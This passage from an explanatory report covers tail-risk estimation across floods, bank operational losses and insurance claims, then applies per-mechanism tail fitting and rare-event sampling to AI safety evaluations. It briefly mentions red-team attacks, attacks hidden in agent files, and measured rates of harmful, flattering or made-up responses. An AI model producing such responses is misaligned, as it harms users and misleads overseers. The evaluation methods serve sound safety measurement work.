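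F(x) = exp(−L1·e^(−x/t1) − L2·e^(−x/t2)).

L1 and L2 are the average numbers of floods per year from each component, and t1 and t2 are the average sizes of those floods. This distribution uses the adding rule again, because L1·e^(−x/t1) is the yearly rate of floods above x from the first component. The river in the worked example follows this distribution, with L1 = 10, L2 = 0.1, t1 of about 4,300 cubic feet per second and t2 of about 17,400.

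Hydrologists estimate all four parameters from the annual peaks by maximum likelihood. If the true tail is a mixture of two exponentials, this fit avoids the false power law that POT can produce. It also allows the curve to steepen for rarer floods. In the worked example, a tenfold longer return period adds about 10,000 cubic feet per second where ordinary floods dominate and about 40,000 where cyclones do.

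However, a single record rarely contains enough information to estimate the second component. Sixty years of data from the example river would include about six cyclone floods, and only about two would exceed 20,000. Fiorentino, Versace and Rossi (1985), in *Regional flood frequency estimation using the two-component extreme value distribution*, acknowledge that an estimate from one record is very uncertain because the model has four parameters. They recommend combining records from similar rivers, even for a river that has its own gauge.

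In a regional analysis, the hydrologist typically divides each river's floods by its mean annual flood, fits one curve to the pooled data, and multiplies the result by the local mean. Arnell and Gabriele (1988), in *The performance of the two-component extreme value distribution*, tested the regional method on simulated floods and found its estimates relatively unbiased. The method requires the rivers to have similarly shaped flood distributions, and pooling adds less information if the same storm caused floods on many of them. Totaro, Kuczera and Iacobellis (2024), in *Goodness-of-fit, identifiability and extrapolation*, re-examined whether a single site's record is enough to fit the distribution. A mixture with four or more parameters can fit a record more closely, but that flexibility makes its parameters harder to estimate.

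### Evidence from outside the gauge record

Hydrologists can learn about rare floods from newspapers, marks on buildings, scarred trees and old sediment. Paleoflood data are geological and botanical evidence of floods from before human records. To use any of this evidence, hydrologists estimate a perception threshold for each year, the smallest flood that would have left evidence known today. If a year has no such evidence, they enter its flood as an unknown value below the threshold.

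Historical and paleoflood evidence can greatly change the estimated rarity of the largest flood. In June 1965, Plum Creek in Colorado peaked at 154,000 cubic feet per second. The next-highest peak in the gauge record was 4,430. Based on the gauge alone, the 1965 flood would be the largest in less than half a century, but historical and paleoflood evidence suggests it may be the largest in more than 900 years. Bulletin 17C requires hydrologists to keep such floods in the analysis and look for evidence of how rare they are.

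Geological evidence can also limit the rate of floods that the gauge has missed. River terraces along the North Platte in Wyoming show that no flood has exceeded 45,000 cubic feet per second in the past 7,000 years. The 3/m rule then gives an upper 95% limit of about 3 in 7,000, or one in 2,300, on the annual probability of such a flood. This limit covers all the mechanisms that operated in that time, whether or not the gauge recorded them. It is valid for the future only if the climate and the river remain similar enough.

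If a river's record contains no hurricane floods, the Work Group advises checking longer records nearby. If those records show that hurricanes matter, the hydrologist can estimate the missing floods by putting the rainfall from past hurricanes into a model of the watershed. The number of hurricane floods divided by the number of years searched is p in the weighted formula.

Models are also useful downstream of a dam. An effective reservoir reduces moderately large floods, so the upper part of the observed frequency curve is nearly flat. A flood large enough to overtop the reservoir can be as high as it would have been without the dam, but the record is unlikely to include one. The Work Group warns that extending the flat part of the curve can grossly underestimate extreme floods. It recommends modeling how historical or hypothetical floods would pass through the reservoir.

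### Short records, disputed types and dependence

Separating floods by type leaves fewer floods for each curve. Barth and colleagues found that the combined curves tended to have wider confidence intervals in both tails, mainly because each type had a smaller sample. On the Lehigh, every gauge except Bethlehem had fewer than ten tropical-cyclone floods, below the minimum of ten years of data in Bulletin 17C. Breverman and colleagues therefore used the observed frequencies of these floods instead of a fitted curve. They did not pool the gauges, because many of the floods came from the same storms.

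A wider interval is not necessarily a disadvantage, because the single curve's interval is narrower partly due to the assumption that common floods are informative about rare ones with a different cause. Hydrologists can also increase the sample by using every flood above a threshold instead of only the largest each year. Breverman (2023), in *Mixed Populations Flood Frequency Analysis in the Mid-Atlantic Region*, argues that this is particularly useful when splitting a record by cause. The sample of cyclone floods is still limited to those that occurred during the period of record.

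Hydrologists also disagree about how to sort floods into types. Breverman found no single definition of a flood's causal mechanism in the literature. The US National Weather Service distinguishes flash floods from river floods by how fast the water rises. A study in Austria used five types based on rain and snow, and another in Arizona used eight weather patterns. A hydrologist could try several schemes and choose the one that produces the most convenient curve.

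Hydrologists can check for misclassified floods by comparing independent classifications of the same floods. On the Lehigh, the automatic rules matched published storm accounts for all the tropical-cyclone floods but sometimes confused rainfall floods with rain-on-snow floods. These errors probably had little effect on the estimate of the 100-year flood, because tropical cyclones largely determined the upper end of the flood-frequency curve.

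Recent work has tried to make classification more consistent. *Benchmark dataset of historical annual peak floods classified by causal mechanisms* (Hamshaw, Baker and colleagues, 2026) provides expert classifications that developers can use to test automatic methods. The data are in USGS's *Manual Flood Type Classifications for Select U.S. River Basins* and cover 18 gauged watersheds in six basins. The experts recorded whether each flood came from rain, snowmelt or both, along with prior conditions such as frozen ground and the dominant storm type where there was one.

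USGS's *Interagency Flood-Typing and Mixed Population Studies* notes that expert judgements can be hard to reproduce or extend to large datasets. USGS and the Army Corps are using the classifications to compare statistical methods for mixed populations, and they aim to produce national guidance. Some regions need more categories. For example, *Selected Special Conditions Affecting Peak Streamflow and Extreme Floods in Alaska* (2025) includes floods from the sudden draining of glacial lakes.

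The product rule also assumes that the types are independent, although a wet year may bring more floods of several kinds. Dependence has a limited effect for rare floods, because the combined probability is always at least the larger of P1 and P2 and at most their sum. In the worked example, the probability of exceeding 30,000 cubic feet per second must be between 1.8% and 2.8%, and the product rule gives 2.7%. An error in the cyclone curve could easily have a larger effect.

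Dependence is more serious when two causes combine to produce one flood. Rain falling on deep snow can cause a larger flood than either the rain or the melting snow would alone, so neither a curve for pure rainfall nor one for pure snowmelt would account for it. The hydrologist has to assign such floods to one of the types or give them a curve of their own. Christensen and Hayes grouped them with snowmelt floods, so the March 2019 flood helped determine the upper end of the Elkhorn's snowmelt curve.

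## What banks and insurers do with losses of mixed origin

Banks face the hydrologists' problem with operational risk, the risk of losses from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. Payment errors, frauds, computer failures and lawsuits all cause such losses, and the sizes of these losses may follow different curves. Under the Basel II rules, banks with approved internal models had to estimate the total loss that they had a 0.1% chance of exceeding in a year. The rules required only five years of loss data, or three when a bank first adopted such a model. These banks therefore extrapolated from about five years of data to a one-in-1,000-year loss, much further than flood engineers usually do.

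### The loss distribution approach

Frachot, Georges and Roncalli (2001), at the French bank Crédit Lyonnais, gave an early description of the loss distribution approach, which many banks later used. It has five steps:

1. Sort past losses into cells by business line and event type. The Basel categories have eight business lines and seven event types, so there can be up to 56 cells.
2. Estimate each cell's frequency, the number of losses per year. Most banks assume a Poisson distribution.
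3. Fit a severity distribution to the sizes of the losses in each cell.
4. Simulate many years for each cell by drawing a number of losses, drawing a size for each, and adding them up.
5. Combine the cells, allowing for any dependence between them, and find the total that one simulated year in 1,000 exceeds.

Banks need to estimate the sum of a year's losses, whereas hydrologists estimate the chance that any flood exceeds a given level. The two problems are similar when loss severities have a heavy tail, because one huge loss usually accounts for most of the total in an extreme year. If a cell has 100 losses a year, the largest loss in a one-in-1,000 year is roughly the size that only one loss in 100,000 exceeds. The bank has to estimate that size from about 500 losses.

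A mixture within the cell can make this estimate much too low. Suppose 99% of the losses follow a power law with a xi of 0.5 and 1% follow one with a xi of 1, both starting at €20,000. This is the earlier two-Pareto mixture with every score squared. Five years of data would include about five losses from the heavier-tailed source, but there is a 90% chance that no loss exceeds the crossover level of about €2 million. A Hill fit to the top 50 losses gives an average xi of 0.52 and a one-in-100,000 loss of about €7.4 million, compared with a true figure of €21.8 million. A typical 95% interval for the forecast is €2 million to €28 million, so the bank could justify almost any figure in that range.

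### What supervisors said about cells and tails

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, issued its guidelines for these models as *Operational Risk* (2011). In the consultation draft, *Operational Risk* (2010), the Committee advised banks to group losses that share common factors into cells. It warned that using too few cells would mix different kinds of loss, while using too many would leave some cells with too little data to model.

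The draft also gave advice on fitting the tail:

- Banks should not use the observed losses alone to describe a heavy tail, because they contain no information beyond the largest loss.
- A bank that fits separate curves to ordinary and large losses should justify the threshold between them statistically. Hill and mean excess plots can help.
- Estimates of the tail's shape can be highly unstable, so banks should report their uncertainty and use tests that give extra weight to the tail.
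- A bank should not switch to a lighter-tailed curve after a very large loss.

This advice addresses several common mistakes, but the recommended plots and tests would rarely detect a gradual mixture such as the two-Pareto example. The main protection is therefore to separate the cells by cause.

US supervisors addressed mixtures more directly. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance for Data, Modeling, and Model Risk Management* (2014) prohibited banks from combining losses with demonstrably different risk profiles in one cell, but let them merge cells with sparse data if they could justify it. Banks could also fit a mixture within a cell if they had good reason to think the losses differed in kind, as with fraud, where individuals may cause many small losses and organised crime a few large ones.

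The Federal Reserve discouraged mixtures of more than two distributions, because small datasets often appear to contain separate groups when they do not. It also advised banks to be suspicious of any component with a very low weight, because such a component is probably fitted to only a few losses. This advice sensibly guards against overfitting, but a low-weight component can also determine the far tail. A bank can seldom tell from the loss amounts alone whether the component is real or a result of overfitting, so it needs evidence about what caused those few losses.

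### Infinite means and the end of internal models

Operational losses can have extremely heavy tails. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) reports tail indices between 0.7 and 1.2 for eight business lines (xi between about 0.8 and 1.4). Six of the eight lines had a tail index below 1, and therefore an infinite mean. Each business line includes several types of loss, and this mixing may have contributed to the estimates.

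If xi is above 1, the modelled mean loss is infinite, although no bank can lose an infinite amount. The average of past losses then doesn't settle down as data accumulate, because new record losses keep raising it. One cell with an infinite mean makes the mean of the whole bank's annual loss infinite, however light the other tails are. Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin (2006), in *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk*, used examples and simulations to examine how such tails affect the loss distribution approach. They also questioned how banks used extreme value theory and how much benefit they could expect from diversification.

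Raising xi from 0.9 to 1.1 multiplies a Weissman forecast by 6.3 for a loss 10,000 times rarer than the threshold. Under the Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2019), a bank's capital requirement equalled the output of its own model, so a small change in the fitted tail could change the requirement by billions.

In 2016 the Basel Committee proposed withdrawing internal models for operational risk, citing their complexity and the lack of comparability between banks. The standardised formula agreed in 2017 takes between 12% and 18% of a measure of the bank's business volume, based mainly on its income, and multiplies the result by a factor that depends on the bank's average annual losses over ten years. The EBA's *Policy Advice on the Basel III Reforms* (2019) considered letting supervisors fix this factor at 1 for medium-sized and large banks, which would remove the effect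 of past losses.

The formula makes banks easier to compare, but it does not extrapolate a tail and cannot show which kind of loss is most dangerous. The decision also does not prove that the internal models were wrong. If 100 banks had used perfect models for ten years, only about one annual loss would have exceeded its forecast, too few to tell good models from bad ones. Banks also had a financial incentive to choose models that gave low capital requirements. An AI developer that needs a low forecast to release a model would have a similar incentive, and its evaluators would have as much freedom as banks had to choose thresholds and curves.

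### Filtering out changes in volatility

Market risk is the risk of losses when prices move. Prices move much more on some days than others, and turbulent days tend to come in clusters. Pooling calm and turbulent days produces a mixture, though analysts can partly remove this source of mixing.

Suppose that daily returns on a share are normal with a mean of zero, and that nine days in ten are calm, with a standard deviation of 1%, while the rest are turbulent, with a standard deviation of 3%. In the pooled data, one day in 1,000 has a loss above 7.0%. But the chance of such a loss is 1 in 100 on a turbulent day and practically zero on a calm one. The one-in-1,000 loss is 3.1% for calm days and 9.3% for turbulent days, so the pooled figure is too high for calm days and too low for turbulent ones.

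McNeil and Frey (1999), in *Estimation of Tail-Related Risk Measures for Heteroscedastic Financial Time Series*, remove this source of mixing before they fit the tail:

1. Take the last 1,000 daily returns, with losses counted as positive.
2. Fit a model of how the mean and volatility change from day to day. They use a GARCH model, in which tomorrow's variance is a0 + a1·(today's surprise)² + b·(today's variance). The surprise is the difference between the actual and expected return.
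3. Divide each day's surprise by the volatility estimated for that day. The results are called residuals.
4. Fit a generalized Pareto curve to the excesses of the 100 largest residuals, and use it to estimate a high quantile z.
5. Forecast tomorrow's loss at that quantile as the expected value plus tomorrow's volatility times z.

McNeil and Frey tested the method on several historical series by comparing each forecast with what happened next. Its one-day forecasts were better than those from fitting the tail to unfiltered returns or from a GARCH model with normal residuals. The normal model was especially poor at predicting the average size of losses beyond the forecast level. Qiu (2019), in *Estimation of Tail Risk Measures in Finance*, also found that filtering with a GARCH model could improve the fit and the tail estimates.

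The residuals in McNeil and Frey's data still had heavier tails than a normal distribution, so changing volatility explained only part of the heavy tail in returns. Filtering removes only what the volatility model can predict. In January 2015, for example, the Swiss National Bank stopped keeping the euro above 1.20 francs, and the euro lost more than 10% of its value against the franc in a day. The exchange rate had hardly moved in the months before, so recent volatility was a poor predictor of the drop.

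These tests are also much easier than testing a forecast of a one-in-1,000-year loss. A sample of 1,000 days contains about ten losses beyond the 99th percentile, so forecasting that percentile requires no extrapolation. With about 250 trading days a year, losses should exceed a correct forecast two or three times a year, and a bad model soon becomes obvious. Degen, Embrechts and Lambrigger (2007) warn against being too optimistic about transferring tools from market risk to operational risk.

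An evaluator could use the same idea if something measurable before the model responds, such as the length of an agent's task, predicted the spread of failure scores. Recent scores would not help if prompts were drawn independently, because high scores would not cluster the way large market losses do in a turbulent week.

### Large claims, catastrophes and spliced models

Insurers often model ordinary claims, large claims and catastrophes separately. They may forecast the total cost of ordinary claims from past averages and fit a power law to individual large claims. For catastrophes, they often simulate thousands of possible storms or earthquakes and calculate the damage to the buildings they insure. A hurricane can cause a huge total loss through thousands of moderate claims, and a curve fitted to individual claim sizes would not show that risk.

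Only the catastrophe category is defined by cause. Insurers separate large claims from ordinary ones by size, and a spliced model does this within one distribution. It fits one curve, often a lognormal, to claims below a threshold u and a generalized Pareto to claims above it. The upper part is the POT formula with k/m replaced by q, the fraction of claims above u. Splicing helps because thousands of small claims no longer determine the shape of the tail, but it fits every claim above u with a single xi, whether the claims come from one mechanism or several. In the original two-Pareto example, a spliced model with its threshold at the top 1% would underestimate the chance of very high scores as badly as POT does, however much data the insurer had.

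The join can even let ordinary claims influence the tail. The Basel draft told banks to avoid jumps where the two curves meet. One way is to make their densities equal at u, which requires

sigma = q·H(u)/((1 − q)·h(u)),

where h is the density of the bulk curve and H(u) is the probability it gives to values below u. An error in the bulk curve near the threshold then changes sigma, and with it the forecast for very large claims.

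Frigessi, Haug and Rue (2002) avoid choosing a fixed threshold by combining a light-tailed curve with a generalized Pareto curve that gets more weight as losses grow. The transition between the two curves is gradual, but the far tail still has only one shape parameter, xi.

Other models let two components overlap over the whole range. *Modeling and estimating skewed and heavy-tailed populations via unsupervised mixture models* (2025) fitted such a mixture of a lognormal and a generalized Pareto distribution to operational losses at the Italian bank UniCredit. Goodness-of-fit tests supported the mixture but not either distribution alone. The method does not use the causes of the losses, so the two components may be the body and tail of a single mechanism. The paper also compares its risk estimates with observed quantiles, but this provides little evidence about losses rarer than those in the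 data.

Subsidence insurance shows why the cause of a loss matters. Burning Cost (2026), a blog on insurance pricing, describes two kinds of subsidence claim, those for minor cosmetic cracks and those for structural failures that require demolition. A single curve fitted to both kinds fits neither well. A surveyor can usually tell which kind a claim is, so an insurer could fit a separate tail to each, even if many claims of the two kinds were similar in size.

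### Losses from other banks and from experts' scenarios

However well a bank sorts its losses into cells, its records cannot include a type of loss it has never had. Basel II therefore required banks to supplement their own loss data with external loss data, expert scenarios and indicators of their business environment and controls. For example, Société Générale lost €4.9 billion in 2008 through one trader's unauthorised positions, a kind of event missing from most banks' records.

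The Basel draft shows that banks had little internal data on very large losses. In a 2008 survey, 41 banks reported about 115,000 losses of €20,000 or more over three years. Fewer than 40 of these exceeded €100 million, which is less than one per bank.

The table gives the median percentage of the capital charge that came directly from each source. The figures do not add up to 100 because each is a separate median across banks.

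| Region | Scenarios | External losses | Internal losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 55 | 37 | 31 |
| Australia | 50 | 27 | 16 |
| Europe | 64 | 38 | 36 |
| Japan | 84 | – | 15 |
| North America | 33 | 37 | 50 |

Banks in Australia and Japan had very few large losses of their own and relied heavily on scenarios. For the typical bank in the survey, judgement about hypothetical events had more direct influence on the capital charge than the bank's own loss history.

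External losses can reveal a missing mechanism, but public databases overrepresent large losses because journalists rarely report small ones. If losses have a xi of 0.5 and the chance of a public report is proportional to the square root of the loss, the reported losses will have a xi of 0.67. Under the draft, banks were to correct for such biases, adjust external losses for differences in business and scale, and choose relevant losses by the same rules regardless of size, much as hydrologists should classify a flood without considering its size.

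In a scenario exercise, managers and risk experts estimate how often a specified event might happen and how much it would cost. The bank can then add the estimated rate to the rate from its fitted curve, using the hydrologists' rule for combining rates. For example, if the curve predicts a loss above €50 million once in 1,000 years, and the experts expect a legal settlement of that size once in 200 years, the combined rate is 0.006 a year, or once in 167 years. This counts some losses twice if the curve already includes similar settlements.

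Experts' estimates are subjective, and the draft lists several sources of bias, including anchoring on a suggested number and giving too much weight to events that come easily to mind. Many banks had about 20 times as many scenarios above €10 million as actual losses of that size. Even so, the frequencies implied by scenarios and internal losses were broadly consistent. This agreement only weakly supports the scenarios, because experts normally see the internal losses before making their estimates.

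In a stress test, a bank assumes a particular event, such as a market crash or a week without its payment system, and calculates what it would lose. The result can show that the event would be ruinous even if nobody can say how rare it is. McNeil and Frey suggest that a tail fitted to unfiltered returns can help with stress testing, because it can indicate, for example, the size of a daily loss expected once in five years. The result of a stress test still depends on which events the bank thinks of testing.

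### How finely to divide the losses

Small cells contain few large losses. The banks in the 2008 survey averaged about 650 losses above €100,000. Spread evenly over 56 cells, that would be about 12 per cell, and the standard error of a Hill estimate would be 29% of the estimate. The banks averaged only 16 losses above €5 million, or about one for every three or four cells. A bank that combined all its cells would have much narrower intervals, but they could exclude the true value, as in the earlier two-Pareto example.

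An intermediate approach shares some parameters across classes and lets others vary. Chavez-Demoulin, Embrechts and Nešlehová, in *Quantitative Models for Operational Risk*, fitted a POT model to three classes of loss at once. Loss frequency followed the same pattern over time in every class, but each class had its own xi, sigma and average frequency. In the first class, the expected loss beyond the 99th percentile was four times the percentile, compared with 1.5 times in the third, a difference that a single xi would have hidden.

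Credibility theory, which insurers use to combine individual and group experience, offers another compromise. *A "Toy" Model for Operational Risk Quantification using Credibility Theory* (2009) applies it to cells with power-law losses, and uses the bank's other losses, industry data and expert opinion to steady each cell's estimate. In a simplified version, the cell's own estimate of xi gets the weight

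V/(V + s²),

where V is the variance of the true xi between cells and s is the standard error of the cell's estimate. The average across cells gets the remaining weight. Suppose a cell has ten large losses and an estimated xi of 0.9, with a standard error of 0.28. If the average xi is 0.6 and the true values have a standard deviation of 0.2, the cell's estimate gets a weight of one third and the combined estimate is 0.70.

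This reduces the average error across many cells, but it can be dangerous for an unusual one. If that cell's true xi is 0.9, the method moves the estimate in the wrong direction, and estimates move furthest for cells with few losses. Insurers with too few large claims have a related option. The Swiss Solvency Test, for example, provides default tail parameters for insurance losses.

A bank that divides its losses into cells must also decide how the cells depend on each other. Of the banks in the 2008 survey, 29% did not model dependence. Another 43% used copulas, functions that combine separate distributions into a joint one, and most of those banks chose a Gaussian copula. The Basel draft warned that Gaussian models may underestimate how often extreme losses occur together. If several losses have the same cause, banks can avoid part of the problem by recording them as one loss.

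The Federal Reserve required banks to add up the capital for each cell unless they could justify their estimates of dependence. This is usually cautious for moderately heavy tails. If eight independent cells have the same power-law tail, the one-in-1,000-year loss for all eight combined is roughly 8^xi times the loss for one. For a xi of 0.5, that is 2.8 times, well below the eight times that addition gives. But for a xi of 1.25, it is 13.5 times, so addition would give too low a total even though the cells are independent.

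Dependence can cause the same problem when the means are finite. Chavez-Demoulin and colleagues give an example with eight cells, each with a xi of two thirds. The cells' one-in-1,000-year losses add up to about 790, but the upper bound for the combined loss is 1,930 if nothing is known about the dependence. The combined loss is this high when all the cells have bad years together but their largest losses fall in different years, which makes all of those years disastrous.

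These difficulties arise because a bank adds up its losses. If it only needed to estimate the chance of at least one loss above a given level, dependence would matter much less, as it does for floods.

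## Forecasting each failure mechanism separately and adding the results

Hydrologists sort floods by cause, and banks sort losses into categories, before fitting the tail of any distribution. Evaluators can do the same with failure scores. If they have too few examples of a rare kind of input, they can usually collect or write more, whereas a hydrologist has to wait for another hurricane.

### The procedure

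1. Before seeing any scores, list the mechanisms. Define each by a cause that a reader could recognise without knowing the score, such as a kind of attack or task, and add a category for unclear cases.
2. Label every evaluation input, still without looking at the scores.
3. Estimate each mechanism's weight w_i from a random sample of deployment traffic, or from the best available guess at that traffic.
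4. Fit a tail to each mechanism's scores, with its own threshold u_i. If k_i of its m_i scores exceed the threshold and the tail is a power law, then S_i(x) = (k_i/m_i)·(x/u_i)^(−1/xi_i). POT and the Gumbel-tail method have equivalent formulas.
5. Add the weighted survival functions: S(x) = w_1·S_1(x) + w_2·S_2(x) + …
6. Draw every weight and every xi at random from its estimated error distribution, recompute S(x), and repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the forecast's range.

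Each input has exactly one label, so the terms can be added, just as hydrologists add the yearly rates of different types of flood. An input that combines two mechanisms, such as a long agent task with an attack hidden in one of its files, needs its own category.

Some causes are visible only in the response, such as an agent misreading a tool's output. Labelling them takes less work if the evaluation set is a random sample of deployment traffic. The product w_i·k_i/m_i then equals k_i/m, the share of all inputs that exceed the threshold through mechanism i, so labellers need to label only the responses above the lowest threshold.

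### The running example with labels

In the two-Pareto example, 99% of inputs come from a mechanism with a xi of 0.25 and 1% from one with a xi of 0.5. An evaluation set of 10,000 inputs therefore contains about 100 labeled as coming from the heavier-tailed mechanism. Both power laws start at a score of 1, so the evaluator can use every score.

For the heavier-tailed mechanism, the Hill estimate is 0.5 on average, with a standard error of 0.5/√100, or 0.05. This mechanism contributes 0.01 × 100^(−1/0.5), or 1.0 per million, to the chance of scoring above 100. The common mechanism adds 0.99 × 100^(−4), or 0.01 per million. The total of 1.01 per million matches the true value. A pooled Hill fit to the top 100 of the same scores gave 0.036 per million.

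The 95% interval for the heavier mechanism's xi is 0.402 to 0.598. At these two values, the forecasts are 0.12 and 4.5 per million. The weight, estimated from 100 labelled inputs, has a relative standard error of 10%, but including this error only raises the upper end to 4.6. The two ends differ by a factor of almost 40, but this interval is much more reliable than the pooled one, because about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true chance.

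The average of the simulated forecasts from step 6 is about a third higher than the central forecast, because an overestimate of xi raises the probability by more than an equal underestimate lowers it. Someone planning for the expected number of failures should use that average.

To save work, readers could label only the 1,000 highest-scoring responses instead of all 10,000. They would find about 31 from the heavier mechanism. The central forecast would stay the same, but its range would widen to between 0.02 and 8 per million.

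If a classifier does most of the labelling, people should still check every input in the small groups. Misplacing 1% of the common inputs in the heavier mechanism's group would lower the forecast to about 0.1 per million.

Separate fits are also easy to update. If someone publishes an attack and the heavier mechanism's share of traffic rises from 1% to 5%, the evaluator can change the weights and get a new forecast of about 5 per million without scoring anything again. This works only if the new attackers' prompts resemble the old ones, because better prompts also change xi.

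### Cross-tail estimation

Haxholli and Lorenzi also fit each component separately, but to estimate the xi of the whole mixture. By their theorem, the mixture's xi equals the largest component xi if that largest value is positive. The simple version of cross-tail estimation therefore estimates xi for every component and returns the largest estimate.

The largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, because it is often one that erred upwards. Suppose an evaluator has 20 mechanisms, all with a true xi of 0.25, and 10 exceedances from each. The largest of the 20 Hill estimates is about 0.42 on average. Putting 0.42 into Weissman's formula for an input 10,000 times rarer than the threshold gives a score nearly five times too high. With 100 exceedances from each mechanism, the largest estimate would average 0.30.

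To reduce this bias, Haxholli and Lorenzi split each component's scores into several groups, estimate xi in each group, and average the estimates for each component before taking the largest. With this method, 1,000 scores were enough for the mixture of two equally common power laws described earlier, and 5,000 were enough when the heavier-tailed component made up 20% of the mixture. Pooled fits had failed at both sizes.

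Averaging the estimates does not reduce variance by itself. If an evaluator splits 100 exceedances into ten groups of ten, the average of the ten Hill estimates has the same variance as a single estimate from all 100. Haxholli and Lorenzi get a lower variance because they let the number of exceedances grow more slowly than the sample size, for example as its square root. A sample of 1,000 would then have about 32 exceedances, but ten groups of 100 would have ten each, or 100 in all. Using more exceedances reduces the variance, but it also lowers the threshold and may increase bias.

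Cross-tail estimation also depends on the theorem's conditions. Haxholli and Lorenzi tested it on the simulation in which they shifted lighter-tailed components to higher scores. It recovered the largest component xi, as they intended. But the shifts gave the mixture a xi of 4, so a forecast based on any smaller estimate would have been too low.

A forecaster needs the weights as well as the largest xi, so adding weighted survival functions is more useful than choosing a single shape. Adding them does not entirely remove the upward bias, however. With 20 equally common mechanisms and 10 exceedances from each, the summed forecast for scores 10,000 times rarer than threshold exceedances would be almost six times too high on average, because the few mechanisms with overestimated shapes would make up most of the sum. A single fit to all 200 exceedances would give a forecast only about 1.2 times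 too high. Evaluators should therefore keep the list of mechanisms short and separate two of them only when they have a reason to expect different tails.

### Oversampling a rare mechanism

The range in the running example is wide because only 100 of the 10,000 scores come from the heavier mechanism, which is the one that matters. An evaluator can score more inputs of that kind and weight the scores to correct for the oversampling. If half of the scored inputs belong to the heavier mechanism, each of them gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each common input gets a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98.

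The table shows the forecast range for different numbers of inputs from the heavier mechanism. In every row, the evaluator estimates the weights by labelling 10,000 inputs from deployment traffic, without needing to score them. The central forecast is 1.01 per million throughout.

| Heavier-mechanism inputs scored | Standard error of xi | Chance of scoring above 100, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.158 | 0.01 to 34 |
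| 100 | 0.050 | 0.12 to 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.54 to 1.8 |
| 5,000 | 0.007 | 0.73 to 1.4 |

The first row shows what a random evaluation set of 1,000 would typically provide, which is almost useless. Going from 100 inputs to 5,000 divides the variance of the log forecast by 32. If the weights were known exactly, it would divide it by 50, but at 5,000 inputs the error in the weights is no longer negligible, and labelling more traffic helps about as much as scoring more inputs.

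Oversampling also helps an evaluator who only counts scores above a level. With m_i scored inputs from each mechanism and known weights, the variance of the estimated chance is

w_1²·S_1(1 − S_1)/m_1 + w_2²·S_2(1 − S_2)/m_2,

where S_1 and S_2 are the mechanisms' chances of exceeding the level. For a fixed total, the variance is lowest when each m_i is proportional to w_i·√(S_i(1 − S_i)). In the running example, the best split for a score of 100 is about half and half, and it gives a variance 25 times lower than a random sample of the same size. For a score of 20, the heavier mechanism should get only 17% of the inputs.

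Counting is still too noisy at a score of 100, because 5,000 inputs from the heavier mechanism would contain an average of only 0.5 scores above 100. The standard error is about twice the true chance. The rest of the precision comes from extrapolating within the mechanism, which assumes that its tail keeps the same shape.

The extra inputs must also resemble the ones that users will send. If a red team writes 5,000 attacks, the fitted tail describes that team's attacks. Fifty paraphrases of each of 100 attacks contain less information than 5,000 independent attacks, so the standard errors in the table would be too small. Collecting 5,000 real examples for a mechanism whose inputs make up 1% of traffic would mean searching about 500,000 inputs.

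### Sampling rare failures instead of extrapolating to them

Other methods make failures appear in the sample and then correct the estimate for how they did so. Much of this work starts from a problem that Wu and Hilton (2025) pose in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They fix a distribution of inputs and ask how often the model's most likely next word, or part of a word, is a particular rare one.

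Parulekar and Liu divide Wu and Hilton's methods into two kinds. One kind searches for inputs that favour the target and reweights them by how likely they were in the original distribution. These searches often find nothing and return zero. The other kind splits each of n internal activations into a part that favours the target and a remainder, then combines every part with every remainder. This produces n² artificial activations from n real ones, but it treats the two parts as independent. When they are not, the method tends to overestimate the probability of rare events. Parulekar and Liu found that this method scored best when the error measure penalised underestimates heavily, and that their own method was usually better when the measure penalised both kinds of error equally. A safety evaluator might reasonably prefer the first measure.

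Most later methods estimate how often the model responds badly to a fixed query. They therefore provide more accurate elicitation probabilities for a tail forecast but do not replace the forecast itself.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling, with responses from an unsafe version of the model. If the original model would produce response x with probability p(x) and the unsafe version with probability q(x), the estimate from N responses is

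(1/N)·Σ h(x)·p(x)/q(x),

where h(x) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. The average over many repetitions equals the true probability, provided that the unsafe version can produce every harmful response that the original model can. Besides its 10- to 20-fold saving on harmful requests, the method also worked for flattery and made-up facts in answer to harmless questions. The saving was largest for the rarest behaviour.

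In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample every word from the original model instead. Their program generates many responses in parallel, each with an equal share of the total weight. It pauses at intervals to group the unfinished responses by a guide signal, such as a harmfulness score or the model's internal activations. It then copies responses in sparse groups, drops some in crowded ones, and divides each group's weight equally among its members. If two responses with a weight of 1/1,000 each become 100 copies, each copy gets a weight of 1/50,000. The estimate is the total weight of the finished responses that count as failures.

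This estimate is unbiased for any guide signal, but a poor signal makes it very noisy. In one test, the true probability of a toxic story was about 1.2 in 100,000 and each run used 14,336 samples. With a random guide signal, 91% of runs returned zero, slightly worse than the 84% expected from plain sampling. The harmfulness score alone was also less efficient than plain sampling on this prompt, because it is hard to predict from a story's first few words how it will continue. The best signals used internal activations early in the story and the harmfulness score later, and were about twice as efficient as plain sampling.

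Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, vary the prompts instead of the responses. They divide a very small probability into a product of larger ones:

1. Draw 1,000 prompts at random from a chosen distribution and score the model's responses.
2. Set a level that the top 100 scores reach.
3. Make small changes to those 100 prompts to get 900 more that also reach the level.
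4. Repeat with the new set until the level reaches the target. Each completed level multiplies the probability by 0.1.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the target was a response of at least 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The successive levels were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the last set reached 20,000. The estimated probability was therefore 0.1³ × 0.335, or 3.4 in 10,000. This estimate took 3,700 evaluations, and plain sampling of the same number of prompts would have found about one such response.

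The method needs no access to the model's weights. But Eshra and colleagues built their prompts from random points in a small model's vocabulary, so the prompts were quite unlike ordinary traffic. Replacing that small model with another changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. They say their figures do not estimate how common the behaviours are in deployment, and they claim accuracy only in the range where they could compare their estimates with plain sampling.

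### Failures that the sampling does not reach

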